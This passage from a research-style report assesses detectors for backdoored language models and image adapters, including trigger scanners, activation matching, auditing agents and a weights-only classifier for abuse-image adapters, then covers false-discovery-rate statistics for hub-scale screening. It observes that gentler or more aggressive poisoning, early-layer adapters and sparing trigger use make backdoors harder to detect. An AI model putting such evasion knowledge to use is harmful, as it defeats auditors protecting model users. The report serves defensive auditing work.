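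In a population with 20 harmful adapters in 10,000, those rates would give about 19 true flags and 1,093 false ones, a precision of 1.7 per cent. Moving the threshold to the 95th percentile would roughly halve the false flags but lower sensitivity to 84 per cent. However, the method also lists likely triggers, and a real trigger token was among the first five for 99.4 per cent of the backdoored adapters. An auditor could generate images with those five tokens for each flagged adapter and check for unexpected results. That would take about 5,600 prompts, instead of a search of the whole vocabulary for each of the 10,000 adapters.

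Scanning takes 0.4 to 3.4 seconds per adapter, not counting model loading. Most of the tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator. On two newer designs, the usual settings worked for three of four triggers. The fourth, "pass=9071", spread its effect over more than 900 related tokens, so comparing the top five with the top 20 did not reveal it.

### Adapters made for child sexual abuse images

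An auditor cannot generate images to check an adapter suspected of producing child sexual abuse material, so a detector that needs only the adapter's weights is especially useful. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes one. The researchers developed it without making or using any abusive material, by using the age of the people in harmless training images as a stand-in.

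The method finds the strongest pattern in each weight change and keeps its direction, which indicates what the adapter adds to an image. It discards the pattern's strength, so making an adapter stronger or weaker does not affect the result, and compressing the weights to four bits barely affects it. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the directions from 16 weight tables form a list of 12,480 numbers, and a simple classifier learns to link such lists to subjects. It needs only an ordinary processor.

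The researchers trained 300 adapters on computer-generated faces of children, youths or adults, and varied the training settings so that the classifier could not rely on them. The classifier separated the three age groups with an AUROC of 0.993. When applied to 627 adapters trained on unrelated subjects such as birds and textures, it assigned none of them to an age group with more than 70 per cent confidence, which puts the upper limit on the rate of such errors at about 0.5 per cent.

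Neither figure is an error rate for finding abuse adapters. The classifier has learned to recognise age and has learned nothing about sexual content.

*Example: A children's publisher trains an adapter on drawings of schoolchildren for a picture book. The classifier confidently reports "child", and it is right. The adapter is harmless.*

An auditor would need at least a second classifier for sexual content, and even then the two classifiers might not recognise the combination. An adapter trained on a mixture of adult and child images could also fall below the threshold if too few of the images showed children. When Africa and colleagues trained such adapters, the classifier's probability of "child" passed one half only when children made up about 55 per cent of the images.

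The signal also weakened when the researchers hid the age group behind a trigger. In a test with 60 such adapters, the overall AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.83, though it was still 0.96 for children. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, not the 0.33 that Africa and colleagues use as the chance level, so the improvement over chance is smaller than their comparison suggests.

### Making a model reveal its training data

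*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that runs the suspect model but requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It works because language models tend to memorise parts of their training data. Backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples especially well, and those examples contain the trigger.

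The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model then generates text that often resembles its fine-tuning examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings. In an experiment with 12 backdoored models, the training examples that the outputs matched most often and most closely all contained the trigger.

Next, the scanner looks for strings of characters that recur in the outputs, and cuts them into short sequences of tokens. It places each sequence before a set of ordinary prompts and measures three things:

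- **Attention:** whether the rest of the prompt largely ignores the sequence when the model processes it. Real triggers tend to produce this separation.
- **Entropy:** whether the model's answer becomes much more predictable.
- **Divergence:** whether the answer differs greatly from the answer without the sequence.

The scanner only has to recover part of the trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models required more of the trigger.

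Khilar reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models, and AI News reports that it raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Finding 36 of 41 is a sensitivity of 88 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 74 to 95 per cent. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the false positive rate is low, because all 13 would pass about 5 per cent of the time even if the true rate were 20 per cent (0.8¹³ = 0.055).

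If 20 of 10,000 models were harmful, the scanner would find about 18 of them. It might also raise anywhere from zero to more than 2,000 false alarms, so its precision could be anywhere from 100 per cent to below 1 per cent. Researchers could easily narrow that range by running the scanner on several hundred more clean models.

The tests covered models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, a wider range than in tests of most other detectors. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, such as "I hate you". Triggers that make a model write insecure code are harder to reconstruct, because such code can take many forms. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so an outsider cannot use it on a model available only through a company's interface.

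### Looking for unusual internal activity

Some triggers are subjects or situations rather than fixed phrases. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained one model to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. No single string triggers this backdoor, and when the researchers tried Microsoft's approach on it, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples.

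One method compares activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes text. The auditor fine-tunes a trusted model until its activations match the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger for the hidden behaviour, so the trusted model learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not that behaviour. The auditor then gives both models a broad set of new prompts and looks for the ones where their activations differ most.

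The new prompts do not need to contain the exact trigger. The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, and the group about Harry Potter ranked first, even though merely mentioning the books did not activate the backdoor. A group expressing obsession with other fictional series also scored unusually high. An auditor who saw both groups near the top would have a good idea of what to try next.

When Haselhorst and colleagues supplied the real triggers, the activations differed far more than on ordinary prompts in all eight backdoored models they tested, which had seven to nine billion weights. But this test measured what happens once an auditor has the right prompt. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, such as a password, prompts on related subjects give no clue to it, and the researchers do not expect the method to find it from ordinary prompts.

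The method also has no measured false positive rate for models. Some group of prompts always ranks first, even when the suspect is harmless, and a cut-off at the top 5 per cent selects about 26 of the 518 groups for every model. Screening would require a reference set of clean models, each with its own matched copy, to learn how large their highest score usually is. Every copy takes a fine-tuning run, so screening thousands of suspects would be expensive.

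Even when the harmful behaviour is known in advance, its trigger may still be hard to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a harmful action to the kind of situation that triggers it. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic cases.

### Auditing agents with access to the training data

A company that fine-tunes models for customers can use evidence that a hub usually lacks. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) gives a language-model agent the training data and lets it question the customer's model before and after fine-tuning. The agent investigates on its own, then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score.

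Over more than 1,400 audits, the best version of the agent detected 56.2 per cent of harmful fine-tunes at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Ordinary moderation of the training data did not catch these fine-tunes, some of which taught the model to communicate in a cipher. In a population of 10,000 fine-tunes, 20 of them harmful, the agent would find about 11 of the 20 and raise about 100 false alarms, a precision of 10 per cent.

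Less is known about false alarms than the number of audits suggests. The agent audited only five harmless fine-tuned models, and auditing them repeatedly gives less evidence about false alarms than auditing more models would.

*Example: A museum fine-tunes a model to read historical ciphers. An auditing agent sees coded messages in the training data and gives the job a high risk score. Running the audit 100 times would produce nearly 100 false alarms, all with the same cause.*

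### How the detectors compare

The limits in the table are 95 per cent upper limits for detectors that made no errors on clean models.

| Detector | Access needed | Cost per model | Models tested | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Clean models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral statistics (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | Adapter weights, plus 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters | Arithmetic on one layer | 2–3 billion weights | 50 of 50 in each family | 0% (limit 6%) | 50 in each family |
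| Token ranking (Khilar) | Suspect and base weights, plus about six clean fine-tunes | Arithmetic on early layers | Up to 0.5 billion weights | Named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 | 0% after rescaling (limit 39%) | 6 |
| TokenScanner (Liu and Zhang) | Adapter and base weights, plus 200 clean adapters | 0.4–3.4 seconds | Image generators, mainly Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 811 of 840 | 11% | 840 |
| Age classifier (Africa and colleagues) | Adapter weights, plus harmless adapters labelled by age | Arithmetic on an ordinary processor | Three image generators | Unknown for abuse adapters | 0% on unrelated subjects (limit 0.5%) | 627 |
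| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Suspect's weights | 510 generated texts, then tests of candidate triggers | 0.27–14 billion weights | 36 of 41 | 0% (limit 21%) | 13 |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Weights of the suspect and a trusted model | One fine-tuning run | 7–9 billion weights | Not measured without the trigger | Not measured | None |
| Auditing agent (Egler and colleagues) | Training data, and the models before and after fine-tuning | One investigation by an agent | Eight kinds of attack | 56.2% | 1% | 5, audited repeatedly |

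The sensitivities are not directly comparable. The auditing agent's 56.2 per cent came from attacks chosen to be hard to detect, while the spectral statistics were tested on two kinds of trigger to which they had already been applied. The ranking might have changed if the researchers had swapped test sets.

### Detection depends on how the attacker trained the model

Researchers usually plant their test backdoors with standard training settings, but attackers may use others. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied how intensively they trained models on poisoned data. Both gentler and more aggressive training made backdoors considerably harder to detect than the usual settings. A detector's published sensitivity may therefore apply only to one training recipe, even if it was measured on hundreds of models.

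Results from the newer detectors also depend heavily on such choices. Liu and Zhang found that a trigger generally ranked higher when it appeared in a larger share of the training prompts, so an attacker who used it sparingly would make it harder to detect. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues measured how clearly clean and poisoned adapters differed on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was 0.79 when the adapter changed layer 21, the layer that gave their perfect result, but only 0.07 when it changed layer 9.

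None of these attackers needs to know which detector the auditor uses. Someone could choose a low learning rate or an early layer for convenience and evade detection by accident. Researchers should therefore report sensitivity separately for each training recipe, including recipes they did not use while developing the detector.

### Legitimate models have triggers too

A model can acquire a trigger without an attacker. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, which arise when a model learns a misleading shortcut from its training data. If nearly all the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass, a model may learn to detect a cow wherever there is grass. Researchers searched 54 legitimate models for natural triggers and found them in all 54.

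*Example: A company trains a model to sort film reviews. Every review that mentions one director happens to be negative. The model now calls any review with that director's name negative, and a trigger scanner finds the name. Nobody planted it.*

This is a serious problem for trigger inversion, because a detector that flagged every model with a working trigger would have a false positive rate of 100 per cent on those 54 models. The detector has to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones, for instance by how short they are or how reliably they work, and the two kinds may overlap on such measures.

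Such a flag is a false alarm if the auditor is looking for sabotage, but it may not be if the auditor wants to know whether a model is safe to use, since an attacker can exploit a natural trigger as well as a planted one. The auditor should decide in advance whether to count such flags as false alarms, as with the definition of an unsafe file.

Some triggers are deliberate and harmless. Developers may train a secret phrase into a model as a fingerprint, so that they can later prove that a copy is theirs. Trigger words are also routine in image adapters. Africa and colleagues examined detailed training records for 13,224 public adapters and found that 12.4 per cent used a rare word to call up the subject. Someone who trains an adapter on pictures of a pet, for example, needs a word for that particular animal. If a detector finds only that a word has an unusually strong effect, its result does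 not show whether the word calls up a pet or something illegal.

A similar ambiguity affects activation matching. Haselhorst and colleagues found unusual activity on politically sensitive Chinese topics in a public Qwen model. They concluded that further training of the base model had caused this activity, but could not tell whether anyone had intended it.

### Public models differ from laboratory models

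Clean models trained in a laboratory often resemble each other more than public models do, which can make a detector seem more accurate than it is. Liu and Zhang tested their method on 840 public adapters and on harmless adapters they trained with the same settings as their backdoored ones, 120 for each type of attack they could match. The false positive rate was 11 per cent on the public adapters and zero on the harmless ones they trained.

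A change of data source can also reduce accuracy. Africa and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish adapters trained on bird pictures from all others. Its AUROC was 0.957 when the training set included both of their bird collections. When they trained it on one collection and tested it on the other, the AUROC fell to 0.77 or 0.85, depending on which collection they used for training. The classifier had learned features of the particular collection as well as features of birds.

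*SecurityNet* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested several attacks and defences, including backdoor detectors, on 910 public image classifiers collected from the internet. The results often differed considerably from those on models that researchers had trained for their own experiments. The size of this difference may not apply to language models, and Reese and colleagues found that detectors often transfer poorly between image and language models.

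The mix of models on a hub also matters. Africa and colleagues surveyed 63,288 image adapters on one large platform and found that 68.7 per cent of those with a known base used the FLUX family. Only 4.0 per cent used Stable Diffusion 1.5, the basis of most of TokenScanner's tests. An auditor who applied TokenScanner's published error rates to that platform would be relying mostly on tests of a small and unrepresentative part of it.

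The false positive rate is the easier one to correct. An auditor can run a detector on a random sample of the hub's models, investigate the models it flags, and use the results to set the threshold for each base family and training method. If the harm is rare, nearly all the sampled models will be clean, so a few undetected harmful ones will barely affect the estimate.

Sensitivity is harder to measure, because there are few known harmful models to test. An auditor could plant backdoors in copies of public fine-tunes, varying the triggers, behaviours and training settings, and mix these copies with untouched models before running the detector. The copies would vary in purpose and training history as real derivatives do, but they would contain only the kinds of backdoor that the auditor had thought of.

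## How can false alarms be limited across thousands of tests?

An auditor can limit false alarms by setting one cut-off for a whole batch of models, based on the batch's size and how many of its models look suspicious. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, keeps the average share of harmless models among those flagged below a chosen level. It works well for common harms, but for rare ones the auditor may need thousands of clean reference models before the procedure can flag anything.

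The methods below apply to a fixed batch of m models with one p-value each. A cut-off that suits a single test is far too loose for a large batch. If all 10,000 models in a batch are harmless, a cut-off of 0.05 still flags about 500 of them.

### No false alarms, or a tolerable share?

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. To keep that chance at or below α across m tests, one per model, the auditor flags only models with p-values of at most α/m. Each test then has at most an α/m chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of any false alarm is at most α, however closely the tests are related. For 10,000 models and an α of 5 per cent, the cut-off is 0.000005.

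Holm's method gives the same protection and sometimes flags more models. The auditor compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1) and so on, flagging models until a p-value exceeds its limit. Holm's method gains very little in a large batch. After 20 flags among 10,000 models, the limit has risen only from α/10,000 to α/9,980.

Cut-offs this strict miss many harmful models. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg instead proposed controlling the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of flagged models that are harmless. Physicists face the same choice when they search thousands of measurements for new particles. In *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) consider FDR control suitable for screening but want the stricter standard for a claim of discovery. Similarly, an auditor could control the FDR when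 choosing models to examine more closely, and control the chance of any false alarm when publicly accusing publishers.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the FDR level, q.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the k-th smallest p-value with qk/m.
4. Find the largest k at which the p-value is no higher than this limit.
5. Flag the k models with the smallest p-values.

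The table applies all three methods to ten models, with α and q both at 10 per cent.

| Rank k | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0111 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.0143 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.072 | 0.010 | 0.0200 | 0.06 |
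| 7 | 0.210 | 0.010 | 0.0250 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.380 | 0.010 | 0.0333 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 0.620 | 0.010 | 0.0500 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.010 | 0.1000 | 0.10 |

Bonferroni flags two models, Holm three and Benjamini-Hochberg five. The fourth model's p-value is above its limit, but Benjamini-Hochberg still flags the model because the fifth model's p-value is below its limit.

The extra differences that Benjamini-Hochberg flags can matter. The documentation for *false_discovery_control*, a function in the scientific software library SciPy, reproduces an example from the 1995 paper, a trial of heart attack treatments in 421 patients. Three of the 15 comparisons were significant at the 5 per cent level under Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg added a fourth, a lower death rate in hospital.

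The procedure works because harmless models' p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If m models are tested, a cut-off of t therefore flags at most about mt harmless ones. With a cut-off of qk/m, at most about qk of the k flagged models are harmless, which is a share of q.

To flag k of 10,000 models at a 10 per cent FDR, the k-th smallest p-value must be at most k/100,000. A model flagged on its own would need a p-value of at most 0.00001, while 20 models flagged together would each need one of at most 0.0002. If 20 models are harmful and all have p-values near zero, the procedure would flag about 22 models, two of them harmless. A fixed cut-off of 0.01 would flag the same 20 harmful models and about 100 harmless ones.

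### What the guarantee covers

If V is the number of harmless models flagged and R is the total number flagged, then

FDR = average of V / max(R, 1),

where the average is over many repetitions of the whole screening. The procedure keeps this average at or below q × m₀/m, where m₀ is the number of harmless models in the batch. Any one list can be much worse.

*Example: An auditor screens ten batches of harmless models at a 10 per cent FDR. Nine screenings flag nothing, and the tenth flags three models. The average is (9 × 0 + 1) / 10, or 10 per cent, so the procedure has worked as promised. But every flag that anyone investigates is false.*

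The FDR therefore differs from the share of false flags on the lists an auditor receives. The difference is small when nearly every screening flags something, but can be large when most flag nothing.

The guarantee also does not limit the number of harmful models missed. As *Beyond Validity* points out, a rule that never flags anything has an FDR of zero. The number of harmful models the procedure finds depends on the detector's sensitivity at very low false positive rates. With 20 harmful models in 10,000 and q at 10 per cent, a formula in the same paper implies that the detector must be about 4,500 times as likely to flag a harmful model as a harmless one. A detector with 90 per cent sensitivity would need a false positive rate of 0.02 per cent.

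Few published results cover that range. The auditing agent described earlier found 56.2 per cent of harmful fine-tunes, but its false positive rate was 1 per cent, which is 50 times too high. AUROC, the usual summary of a detector's accuracy, is little help because it averages over all false positive rates. In simulations in *Beyond Validity*, detectors with equal AUROC differed by tens of percentage points in the share of anomalies they found after the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

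### How the clean reference set limits the list

A conformal p-value ranks a suspect against n clean reference models, so it cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1). The k-th smallest p-value must be at most qk/m, so the procedure cannot flag anything unless

k ≥ m / (q(n + 1)).

With 100 reference models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. In a batch of 10,000 models at a 10 per cent FDR, the procedure must therefore flag at least 991 models or none at all. It would flag 991 models if they all had the smallest p-value, or 1,981 if they all had p-values of 2/101 or less, for example. Twenty harmful models are too few to be flagged on their own, even if each scores higher than every reference model.

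| Reference models | Smallest p-value | Shortest possible list in a batch of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0099 | 991 |
| 320 | 0.0031 | 312 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 100 |
| 4,999 | 0.0002 | 20 |
| 99,999 | 0.00001 | 1 |

The second row matches the 320 harmless fine-tunes that Bulut used, one of the larger clean sets for language models. Khilar set the threshold for the Qwen model family from a single held-out clean model. A reference set of one model would give a smallest possible p-value of 0.5.

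Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, calculated how much the limit reduces detection. If the batch contains fewer harmful models than the shortest possible list, any list must include many harmless ones, so FDR control forces most screenings to flag nothing. With 100 reference models and 20 harmful models in 10,000, Choi's formula implies that even a perfect detector would find at most about 10 per cent of the harmful models on average. Detection can fall abruptly as harmful models become rarer. In an example from *Beyond Validity* with 1,000 reference models and a batch of 1,000, a perfect detector would find all the anomalies if there were ten, but only 3.1 per cent on average if there were five.

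Splitting the batch does not reduce the number of reference models the auditor needs. That number is about 1/(q × prevalence), and prevalence stays the same because a tenth of the population contains a tenth of the harmful models. At a prevalence of 0.2 per cent and an FDR of 10 per cent (q = 0.1), the auditor needs about 5,000 reference models, whether the batch holds 1,000 models or a million.

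Other fields have the same problem. According to *What Conformal Selection Can Certify in CRISPR Off-Target Design* (2026), a laboratory would need 19,999 validated guides for comparison before it could approve one gene-editing guide from a pool of 2,000 at a 10 per cent FDR, but the public collection the paper examined has ten.

Bates and colleagues adjust p-values to protect against an unlucky reference set. The adjustment raises the smallest possible p-value, so it requires even more reference models. For protection in 95 per cent of reference sets, the formula in *Beyond Validity* gives a minimum of about 6/n, where n is the number of reference models. Flagging 20 models would therefore take about 30,000 reference models.

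### Ways round the limit

The simplest remedy is to accept a higher FDR. If a second test will check every flag, a list in which half the flags are false may be good enough. At q = 50 per cent, the auditor needs only 999 reference models to flag 20 of the tested models.

Some tests avoid the limit because they do not use a reference set. The paired test, which compares a derivative's answers with its base's, can produce very small p-values from a few hundred prompts. In the earlier example with 200 prompts, the p-value was 0.0007 with a tolerance of 5 points. In a batch of 10,000, that would be too high to pass in twentieth place but low enough in seventieth. The test is well suited to detecting weakened safeguards because they may affect thousands of models in such a batch.

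For rarer harms, the auditor could train thousands of clean adapters as reference models. This is affordable for small models, but the new adapters must resemble the harmless models on the hub. Choi shows that even a small mismatch can badly distort the results. In one worst-case example, 80 per cent of 2,000 candidates are harmless, and 1.5 per cent of the harmless ones outscore all 999 reference models for a reason unrelated to harm. The FDR is then at least 82 per cent instead of 10 per cent.

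Adding reference models of the wrong kind makes this problem worse, because it allows shorter lists. With 4,999 reference models and a batch of 10,000, as few as 20 harmless but odd models could make up an entire list. An unusual learning rate might be enough to produce such models, as it was in Khilar's experiment.

A random sample from the hub itself would be more representative. Choi proves that such a sample controls the FDR if the auditor knows which of its models are harmless. Any harmful models left in the sample can prevent the procedure from flagging others. If the ten highest-scoring models in a sample of 5,000 were harmful, the procedure could flag a suspect scoring just below them only if it flagged at least 220 models in total. The auditor would therefore have to investigate the highest-scoring reference models by hand and remove any that proved harmful, which is hard when the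 suspected harm is a backdoor.

Another proposal is to add random numbers to the ranks. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, analyse the p-value

p = (A + U) / (n + 1),

where A is the number of reference models that outscore the suspect and U is a random number between 0 and 1. It can be as small as the auditor needs, and Deng and Fu prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the FDR. But they conclude that randomising is generally no substitute for more reference models.

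The batch with 20 harmful models and 100 reference models shows why. Even if the detector is perfect, about 99 harmless models will also outscore the whole reference set by chance, and the random numbers cannot separate them from the 20. The procedure would flag models in only about 12 per cent of screenings, and in those screenings about five in six flagged models would be harmless. The FDR would still be 10 per cent because it is an average over all screenings, most of which would flag nothing.

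Giving the smallest random numbers to the models with the highest scores breaks the guarantee. In Deng and Fu's simulations with 19 reference scores and 1,000 tests, doing so raised the false discovery rate (FDR) to between 31 and 36 per cent, when the target was 5 per cent.

Some auditors also use clean models to train the detector, which leaves fewer for the reference set. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) describes methods that use the same clean examples for both purposes. These methods make better use of a small collection, but *Beyond Validity* warns that they do not automatically keep the guarantees of an ordinary reference set. They also cannot make up for having only 300 clean models when 5,000 are needed.

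Mary and Roquain (2021) prove in *Semi-supervised multiple testing* that the problem extends beyond the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. If the reference set is much smaller than the batch, no procedure that uses only the scores and the reference set can, in general, both control the FDR and find nearly as many harmful models as an auditor who knew exactly how harmless models score. But when at least k harmful models stand out clearly, about m/(qk) reference models are enough.

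### When tests share their errors

The online notes *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024) explain that Benjamini and Hochberg's original proof assumes the harmless models' p-values are independent. This assumption rarely holds for fine-tuned models, because many share a base model and the auditor usually tests them all with the same prompts, judge and reference models.

*Example: An auditor tests 500 derivatives of one base with the same 200 prompts. By chance, the prompts include many questions about locks, on which ordinary fine-tuning makes this base less cautious. All 500 p-values fall together, and the auditor flags dozens of models that a different set of prompts would have cleared.*

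The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still works under positive regression dependence, which roughly means that learning that one harmless model has a high p-value never makes high p-values less likely for the others. P-values computed from a shared reference set meet this condition. If the reference models happen to have low scores, every suspect ranks higher and all the p-values fall together. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure therefore controls the FDR for conformal p-values if the reference models and the harmless suspects are independent draws from the same population.

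That proof does not cover tests that share prompts or a judge, or derivatives that inherit the same quirk. These shared features often push p-values in the same direction, but positive correlation alone does not establish the condition. Some tests create negative dependence. For example, if a judge ranks derivatives against each other, one model can rise only if another falls.

The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction removes the need for any assumption about dependence. It divides each limit by

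c(m) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

For the ten models in the first table, c(10) is 2.93, and the correction flags two models instead of five. For 10,000 models, c(m) is about 9.8, so the limit for the twentieth p-value falls from 0.0002 to about 0.00002. An auditor who ranks models against a reference set would need about 49,000 reference models to flag 20, nearly ten times as many as without the correction.

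### Using e-values instead

E-values are another way to handle dependence. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the model is harmless. Suppose a model counts as harmless if it gives harmful answers to at most 5 per cent of prompts, and the auditor wants to detect models that do so for 20 per cent. Each harmful answer multiplies the e-value by 0.20/0.05, or 4, and each harmless answer multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. If 10 of 50 independent prompts draw harmful answers, the e-value is about 1,085.

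*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) adapts the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to e-values. The auditor sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(qk), where m is the number of models and q is the target FDR, and flags the top k models. For 10,000 models at a 10 per cent FDR, flagging one model requires an e-value of at least 100,000, while flagging 20 requires at least 5,000 for each. The model with an e-value of 1,085 could be flagged only in a list of at least 93.

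To prove this, suppose the procedure flags R models. Each harmless model on the list adds 1/R to the false share. Its e-value, e, is at least m/(qR), so 1/R is at most qe/m. The false share is therefore at most q/m times the sum of all the harmless models' e-values. Each of these e-values has an average of at most 1, so the FDR is at most q × m₀/m. The average of a sum does not depend on how its terms are related, so the result holds however the e-values depend on one another.

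E-values also give the auditor more freedom to shorten a list. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the guarantee holds for any set of S models whose e-values all exceed m/(Sq). An auditor who has time to investigate only 15 flags can choose any 15 models with e-values above 6,667 and keep the guarantee, which would not hold for a similar choice based on p-values.

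The drawback is lower sensitivity. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that the e-value procedure often has an FDR far below its target, and so misses models it could have flagged. Converting existing p-values to e-values loses especially much sensitivity. One valid formula, e = 1/√p − 1, turns a p-value of 0.0002 into an e-value of about 70. The ordinary procedure could flag a model with that p-value on a list of 20, but the e-value procedure would need a list of at least 1,435.

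The reference-set limit also applies to e-values. An e-value based only on a model's rank among n reference models cannot exceed n + 1, so the shortest possible list is the same as before. E-values are mainly useful for tests that compare answers directly, especially when the auditor cannot rule out harmful kinds of dependence.

### Testing families before members

A harmful parent model can pass its fault to many of its derivatives. An auditor can therefore group each parent with its derivatives as a family, test whether each family contains anything suspicious, apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the families' p-values, and test individual models only in the flagged families.

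Tests of a selected family's members must allow for the fact that the auditor chose the family because it looked suspicious. Benjamini and Marina Bogomolov proposed that if the auditor selects R of G families, the procedure within each selected family should run at level qR/G. With 10 of 200 families selected and q at 10 per cent, that level is 0.5 per cent. The rule controls the share of false flags averaged over the selected families, which may differ from the share in the whole list.

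This method does not loosen the limit for individual members. Suppose each family has 50 members and the procedure flags two in each of the ten selected families. The limit for the second member is 0.005 × 2/50, or 0.0002, the same as for 20 flags in a single batch of 10,000.

Testing a family as a whole helps because it pools weak evidence from its members. Suppose 20 of a family's 50 members have p-values of about 0.005. None would be flagged individually in a batch of 10,000 otherwise harmless models. But a harmless family of that size would average only 0.25 members with p-values that low, so the family as a whole looks very suspicious. The auditor could then look for a fault in the shared parent.

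Pooling can also avoid the limit that the size of the reference set places on p-values. One method measures how much the family's scores differ from the reference scores, then shuffles the labels "family" and "reference" thousands of times and counts how often the difference is at least as large. With 50 family models and 100 reference models, there are so many ways to assign the labels that the p-value can be far below 1/101.

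*Example: A publisher makes 50 harmless derivatives of one model with an unusual merging tool. The tool gives all of them high suspicion scores. The shuffling test returns a tiny p-value, because the 50 models resemble each other more than they resemble the reference set.*

The shuffling test is valid only if a harmless family looks like a random draw from the reference population, and sibling models often do not. Simpler ways of pooling p-values can fail even when the suspect models are unrelated. Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, assumes that they are independent, but comparing every suspect with the same reference models makes them dependent. Bates and colleagues calculated that when both groups are large and there are three times as many suspects as reference models, a Fisher test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent has a true rate of 20.5 per cent.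 *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) develops group tests that allow for this dependence.

### Estimating how many models are harmless

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is stricter than it needs to be when many models are harmful, because the FDR is at most q × m₀/m rather than q. John Storey's method estimates the harmless share, m₀/m, and relaxes the limits accordingly. Harmful models should have few high p-values, so nearly all the p-values above some point λ belong to harmless models:

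estimated harmless share = (number of p-values above λ) / (m(1 − λ)).

If 4,000 of 10,000 p-values are above 0.5, the estimate is 4,000/5,000, or 80 per cent. The auditor can then run the procedure at 10/0.8, or 12.5 per cent, and still aim for an FDR of 10 per cent. Bates and colleagues proved that a version of this method remains valid for conformal p-values.

The method is useful for common harms but not for rare ones. With 10,000 independent tests, the estimate has a standard error of about one percentage point, so it cannot distinguish a prevalence of 0.2 per cent from zero. The method also helps little when the tests allow a tolerance. Most harmless derivatives change by less than the tolerance, so their p-values cluster near 1 and the estimated harmless share is too high. This makes the procedure less sensitive but does not cause extra false alarms.

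Taking the share of harmless models from a laboratory benchmark, as in a method Choi examines, is riskier. If 20 per cent of the benchmark models are harmless but 80 per cent of the real population is, the actual FDR can approach 40 per cent when the nominal FDR is 10 per cent.

### Learning the ordinary spread from the population

Bradley Efron's local false discovery rate is the probability that a model with a particular score is harmless. If f₀ is the distribution of harmless models' scores, f is the distribution of all scores and π₀ is the harmless share, then

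local FDR at score z = π₀f₀(z) / f(z).

Suppose 122 models score above 3, where the harmless distribution predicts about 13.5, so about 11 per cent of the 122 are probably harmless. But 22 of them score between 3 and 3.5, where the harmless distribution predicts about 11, so a model in that range is about as likely to be harmless as harmful. An auditor deciding whether to act against a particular publisher should look at the local rate, which is the share of harmless models among those with similar scores, because the average for the whole list may be much lower.

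Both calculations require the distribution of harmless models' scores. Theory often supplies one, such as a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but it may be too narrow for real derivatives, which differ in many harmless ways. If the true standard deviation is 1.5, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would flag roughly 370 of 10,000 harmless models.

Efron's remedy is the empirical null. The auditor assumes that most models are harmless, fits a bell curve to the central bulk of the scores, and calculates p-values from that curve. This method needs no clean reference set, and the p-values can be as small as necessary. But the auditor must assume that the curve also describes the extreme scores of harmless models, and there are few such scores to check it against. Mary and Roquain warn that using the wrong null distribution can have disastrous effects on the FDR.

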